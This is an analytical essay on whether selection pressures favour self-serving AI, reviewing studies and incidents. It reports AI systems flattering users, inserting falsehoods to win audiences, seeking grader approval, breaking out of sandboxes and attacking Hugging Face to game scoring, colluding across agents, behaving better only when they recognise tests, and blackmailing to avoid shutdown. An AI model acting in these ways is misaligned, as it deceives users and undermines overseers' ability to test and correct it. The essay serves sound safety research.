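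Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to survive and gain power. This is separate from selection-pressure arguments, so the record of selection-pressure forecasts does not test it.

### Would the less selfish systems disappear?

Hendrycks expects less altruistic systems to outcompete altruistic ones even if some developers act responsibly. Weak firms often survive for decades, but weak AI systems might not last as long. Selection had a large effect in American retail partly because chains could reproduce a successful shop almost exactly, and a company can copy an AI model even more exactly. Customers may also be able to switch models far more easily than a factory can replace its machines.

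One of Hendrycks's own examples suggests a slower process. Internet Explorer, once a dominant web browser, became known for being slow and insecure. Google released a rival, Chrome, in 2008, but Microsoft didn't retire Internet Explorer until 2022, partly because some websites required it. Companies that build an AI system into their daily work may be just as slow to replace it.

Adding new systems can also stop a takeover. Suppose again that each generation, self-serving systems leave 5% more copies, and that developers replace a random 4% of all systems with new, honest ones. The self-serving share levels off at about 16%. If developers replace only 2%, it levels off at about 58%, and if they replace 5%, the self-serving systems die out. So we can't predict from a small advantage per generation that one kind of AI will take over unless we also know what developers keep adding.

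Even a modest share of selfish AI systems could do serious harm, so AI would not be safe just because selfish systems remained a minority. But that outcome would contradict the forecast that the most influential systems will be selfish, unless the minority held most of the power.

Hendrycks also treats automation as a sign that selection favours AI over humans. But people who lose a job to a machine don't disappear from the population, and they can still vote, regulate and buy. Automation threatens human control mainly if people also give up the power to decide which AI systems to keep.

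### Would competition reward the harm?

Competition made cigarettes more addictive, but it did not stop flying from becoming safer. AI resembles aviation when a failure is obvious and customers know whom to blame. It is closer to tobacco when a system flatters its users or encourages them to depend on it, because they may like the product that harms them. Boudry also compares AI to tobacco, but says that such harm comes from companies seeking profit and not from blind evolution. This distinction matters more to a regulator, who knows which companies to regulate, than to the person harmed.

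Boudry also cites Will Rinehart's argument that AI companies are competing to build better-aligned systems, meaning ones that do what people intend. Newer models score better on alignment tests, and companies retrain models that misbehave. This is evidence that competition can reward good behaviour. But the companies see the scores and select for them, so some of the improvement may reflect skill at passing tests rather than better alignment. Redwood Research warns that training away visible reward-seeking could leave a model with motives that are harder to detect.

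The pressure is worst for a company whose training keeps producing models with bad motives. As Redwood Research describes it, the company can release a model it knows has a problem, train harder against the warning signs and risk hiding the problem, or fall behind its competitors. Without a race, it could take time to look for a better method.

Rules that bind every leading developer would address the problem Hendrycks describes, because a company that waits would lose less ground to its rivals. Such rules might also favour large companies, which can afford inspections and paperwork more easily than small ones, but they could still slow a race between those large companies. A law in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, so the effect would depend largely on how many governments joined and whom they agreed to exempt, as with the minimum tax on company profits.

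## What AI systems have done under selection

Developers already select AI systems by keeping the answers that users like, reinforcing behavior that scores well in training and withdrawing models that misbehave. The results are a first check on Hendrycks's forecast, though most come from short experiments or from companies describing their own products.

### Competition for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes and attention. The model wrote two competing versions of a sales pitch based on a product description, a campaign statement based on a political candidate's biography, or a social media post based on a news article. Another AI model played twenty people with different personalities, who each read both versions and picked one. The researchers then trained the model on the version most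 of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of these comparisons. El and Zou also used GPT-4o, a larger AI model, to check every message against its source for falsehoods and other harms. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method.

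| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims about products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| False claims in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| False claims in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

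The problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Real people also chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 cases when asked which would make them more likely to buy.

The percentages in El and Zou's summary make the effects seem larger than the table does. The summary reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively.

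It is also unclear how often the falsehoods won the audience over. After the simpler kind of training, Qwen's sales pitches won almost exactly half of their contests, yet misleading claims rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or about five more misleading pitches in 1,024 with one pitch per product. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. Comparing the winning messages with the discarded ones would show more directly whether the audience favoured false claims.

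The training program selected messages that a simulated audience preferred. The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't punish false claims, just as smokers couldn't tell which cigarettes were safer. Falsehoods that helped a message win at the reader's expense count as self-serving behaviour, but they aren't evidence of a self-serving goal, because a model can learn to write tempting advertisements without aiming to survive or gain power.

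### Users' approval

In April 2025 OpenAI selected for approval from real people when it updated GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. The resulting model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During training, OpenAI rates a model's answers on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

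The update then had to pass OpenAI's checks before release. It did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

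Users' ratings had favoured agreeable answers, and OpenAI then spread such answers to everyone by releasing the update. This kind of flattery is self-serving, since it won the model approval to the detriment of some users. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model flattered people to stay in use.

The quick withdrawal supports Boudry and Friederich's view that AI systems are domesticated, because people noticed an unwanted trait and removed it within days. But the tests had missed the trait, and people noticed it only because the flattery was so obvious. A model that slowly made its users more dependent on it might have stayed in use much longer.

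### Simulated populations

Training on an audience's choices involves only a few rounds of selection. A simulation can run for many generations, but its designer has to decide in advance how traits affect success.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of AI models, representing each model as a collection of beliefs. Each belief had one value for how good it looked on a safety test and another for how much good or harm it would do in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models with better test scores left more copies, regardless of their beliefs' real effects.

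In the simplest version, both values follow a bell curve centred on zero. If ρ is the correlation between them, the share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is

share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The expected share of beliefs that look good on the test but are harmful is 25% if test results are uncorrelated with real effects (ρ = 0), about 10% if the correlation is 0.8, and zero if the test is perfect. With an uncorrelated test, selection raised the average share from 25% to about 35%, because the test removed beliefs that looked bad and half of those that looked good were harmful.

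Eicher also tried a version with three groups of beliefs, which were good ones, harmful ones that looked equally good, and neutral ones that scored lower. When the harmful group supplied 10% of the beliefs, about 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. Some beliefs in the other two groups were also deceptive from the start, so the increase was smaller than these figures suggest. If, for example, the values in every group varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the other two groups were equally large, about 26% of all beliefs would have been deceptive before any selection.

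Gradually making the test more accurate lowered the final share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the models' scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs made the models' real effects slightly worse. Combining both measures with mutation, which kept introducing new beliefs, lowered the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points and improved the real effects without lowering scores.

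Eicher's simulation selected for test scores and included no real AI system, so it provides no evidence of self-serving behaviour or goals in actual models. It does show how harmful beliefs can spread when a test can't distinguish them from good ones.

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, fixed much less in advance. They filled a simulated world with 16,384 tiny programs made of random bytes. The programs interacted in pairs and used energy for every instruction they ran. They had no built-in command for reproduction, but by chance some arose that copied their own code over their partner's, and these spread.

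The programs could also steal energy from each other, though a fifth of what they stole was lost. Suppose each program receives 24 units of energy and spends 11 on copying itself, and a thief takes 10 units from its partner but keeps only 8. The table shows how much energy a program has left.

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | 13 | 3 |
| Program steals | 21 | 11 |

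A program gains more by stealing, whatever its partner does. But two programs that both steal end up with 11 units each, instead of the 13 each would keep if neither stole. The two countries competing for company profits faced the same kind of choice, and both cut their taxes.

Programs that stole energy ("thieves") did not take over, even though the programs met at random and couldn't remember earlier meetings. When Jha and colleagues varied the size of a theft, thieves made up between about 8% and 31% of the population on average. Thieves could drain so much energy from a pair that neither program had enough left to copy itself.

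This waste was not the whole explanation, because making theft more efficient did not clearly increase the number of thieves. In a simpler model, the outcome depended on when the programs' energy was compared. If the program with more energy after a meeting reproduced, stealing gave an immediate advantage and thieves took over. If the program with more energy before the meeting reproduced, the stolen energy came too late to help, and programs that didn't steal took over.

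The programs' location also affected how they evolved. When some parts of the world had much more energy than others, programs that met only their neighbours became complex and kept plenty of energy, while those that met at random stayed simple and had little. In another version, programs had to do arithmetic to get energy, and they came to favour a task that rewarded both partners over a safer one that each could do alone.

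Nobody chose which of these programs would survive, so the experiment is a case of uncontrolled selection favouring a kind of cooperation. But "cooperation" only meant not stealing energy. The programs still reproduced by erasing their partners, which is highly selfish. Wade's beetles likewise kept their groups small, but partly by eating the young. A 32-byte program has no goals, so the experiment also shows that highly selfish behaviour can arise without them.

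### Training for reward

The behavioural selection model predicts that reinforcement learning can favour AI systems that pursue reward instead of what their developers intended. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have since tested whether this happens during real training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took several versions of a model that OpenAI had saved during one training run, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. According to one set of documents, the grader (the program that scores the model's answers) preferred one style of writing code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

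grader gap = share using style A if the grader prefers A − share using style A if the grader prefers B

If the first copy used style A in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap. The reversal matters because documents that mention a style might make any model use it more, regardless of who is supposed to like it.

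The gap tended to grow from early versions to late ones. When the researchers set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed close to zero. They checked the method on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tasks. On one coding style, that model's gap was 86 points, up from 33 before the training.

The same thing happened in a test of honesty, where a model had to promise not to use a certain tool and then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. The late version's choice to keep or break the promise depended much more on what it had learned about the grader than the early version's did.

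OpenAI's training program selected answers that scored well, and the model became more inclined to follow the grader. This is the most direct evidence yet that selection can change what a model pursues, because the researchers measured the same tendency at several points in training. But it comes from a single training run. The result would suggest a self-serving goal only if the model wanted approval as a way to protect something else, such as its freedom from later changes, and the method can't distinguish that from wanting approval for its own sake.

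Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a model on many tasks that it could pass by cheating. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports that the company wanted to know what its normal training might produce without its efforts to prevent this. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its closed environment and attacked other systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it helped people who asked about making weapons.

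In this experiment, researchers selected for successful cheating and got self-serving behaviour that went well beyond it. Much of that behaviour fits an aim of getting reward, which is different from aiming to survive or gain power. Helping with weapons doesn't obviously earn any reward, so the training may have changed the model more broadly. Like the breeding of fighting dogs, the experiment shows that people can produce a dangerous trait, but it doesn't show how often they will do so by accident.

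In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not intended this. It had also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

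An unintended flaw in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents soon found a way to work out the answers without completing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

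Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Agents that expected to fail anyway had little to lose, and others recruited them by pointing this out, so the risk-taking was not clearly altruistic. In their written reasoning, the agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help each other.

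The attack was self-serving because it helped the agents and harmed Hugging Face. Their reasoning suggests they aimed to pass the test, not to survive or gain power. However, METR relied heavily on other AI agents to read the records, and warns that those agents were often unreliable.

It is also unclear what OpenAI had selected for that led to this behaviour. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If this helped them score well, training may have strengthened the habit, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

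### Better conduct or better concealment?

If selection by developers removes misconduct, newer models should behave better than older ones. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, that AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times during 122 attempts at two cybersecurity tasks in July. The attacks failed, and the institute knew of no harm from the accident. When it replayed the scenario for a follow-up report in October, newer Claude models attacked less often than older ones, but they also said more often that they were in a test.

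In a 2025 study that Eicher cites, Joe Needham and colleagues found that models can often tell when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of several leading models saved during training reasoned about what their grader would reward, without special prompting.

Selecting models by their behavior in tests can produce both better conduct and better concealment of misconduct. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models. Seventy always behave well, 20 misbehave both in and outside tests, and 10 misbehave only outside tests. The developer can reject or retrain the 20 that fail, and retraining can either improve their conduct or teach them to hide their misconduct.

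| | Models that misbehave in tests | Models that misbehave in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 20% | 30% |
| Developer rejects the 20 that fail | 0% | 12.5% |
| Developer retrains them and they learn to behave well | 0% | 10% |
| Developer retrains them and they learn to recognise tests | 0% | 30% |

The test results are perfect in all of the last three cases, but real misconduct falls by two thirds in one and not at all in another. Højmark and colleagues also see reason to doubt good test scores, because a model that shares its developers' aims and one that only seeks reward can behave identically while being graded. Training against misconduct may therefore change what the reward-seeking model expects a grader to reward without changing its aims.

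A well-behaved model may notice that a test scenario is artificial, and more capable models probably notice this more often, so recognising a test doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything. A good result is therefore strong evidence of how a model behaves in that test, but weaker evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Tests that models don't recognise and records of what they do in ordinary use would help to tell good conduct from concealment.

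After Claude models accidentally reached the open internet in four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its records for similar cases and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan flagged. The search found nothing else as severe. The models in those four tests may not have understood that their targets were real, because their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. The search also relied on Claude to judge other Claude models, and it could miss misconduct that left no obvious trace.

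Fixing one kind of misconduct may also leave others untouched. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that in staged scenarios a year earlier, models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. It reports four further kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

Blackmail to avoid shutdown is the behavior in these studies that comes closest to showing a self-serving goal, because the model acts to keep itself running. But a model might also do this to finish an assigned task, or because it is imitating stories about AI from its training data. Even if it did have a goal of survival, the scenario would not show whether selection had produced that goal.

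### Evolution without a breeder

Hendrycks worries most about AI systems that reproduce and change without people deciding which ones survive. AI models have copied themselves in tests, but an exact copy adds no variation for selection to act on.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) came closer to this kind of evolution, using very small language models in a sealed environment. The models passed variations on to their offspring and competed for a fixed amount of computing power. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. A separate line of models learned to play a simple block-catching game when Hintze selected for success at it.

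The models adapted only to what Hintze selected for. One lineage carried a short story that had no effect on its success, and the text gradually filled with errors. In another experiment, Hintze selected only for speed of reproduction, which had seemed a reasonable measure of success. A variant that reproduced quickly but made useless copies took over within 17 generations, and the population then died out.

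Selection can also stop this kind of evolution. Most mutations are harmful, so models that copy themselves more accurately tend to leave more working offspring. Computer programs, unlike living things, can copy themselves perfectly, and in 12 of Hintze's populations the models stopped mutating altogether and so stopped evolving.

Hintze also tried to reproduce a larger language model, still small by commercial standards, by having it teach a successor. On standard tests, the successor recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing. Making a population of good copies this way would take years on the hardware Hintze used, and Hintze concludes that "large, capable models are not on this path". Cheaper computing could change that. Hintze is more concerned about tiny models, which need little computing to reproduce and could evolve to do one harmful thing well.

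Accurate copying improved more than any other trait in Hintze's models, but it does not require a goal and did no harm to people. Jha and colleagues' programs did evolve to copy themselves in ways that harmed others, but they were far simpler than any language model. The main evidence missing is a case in which capable AI systems pass on self-serving traits that become stronger over many generations without people choosing which systems survive.

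That kind of evidence would require measurements like those biologists make on wild sheep and finches. None of the studies above measures how strongly flattery or reward-seeking carries over from one release to the next, even in commercial models, whose ancestry the developers know.
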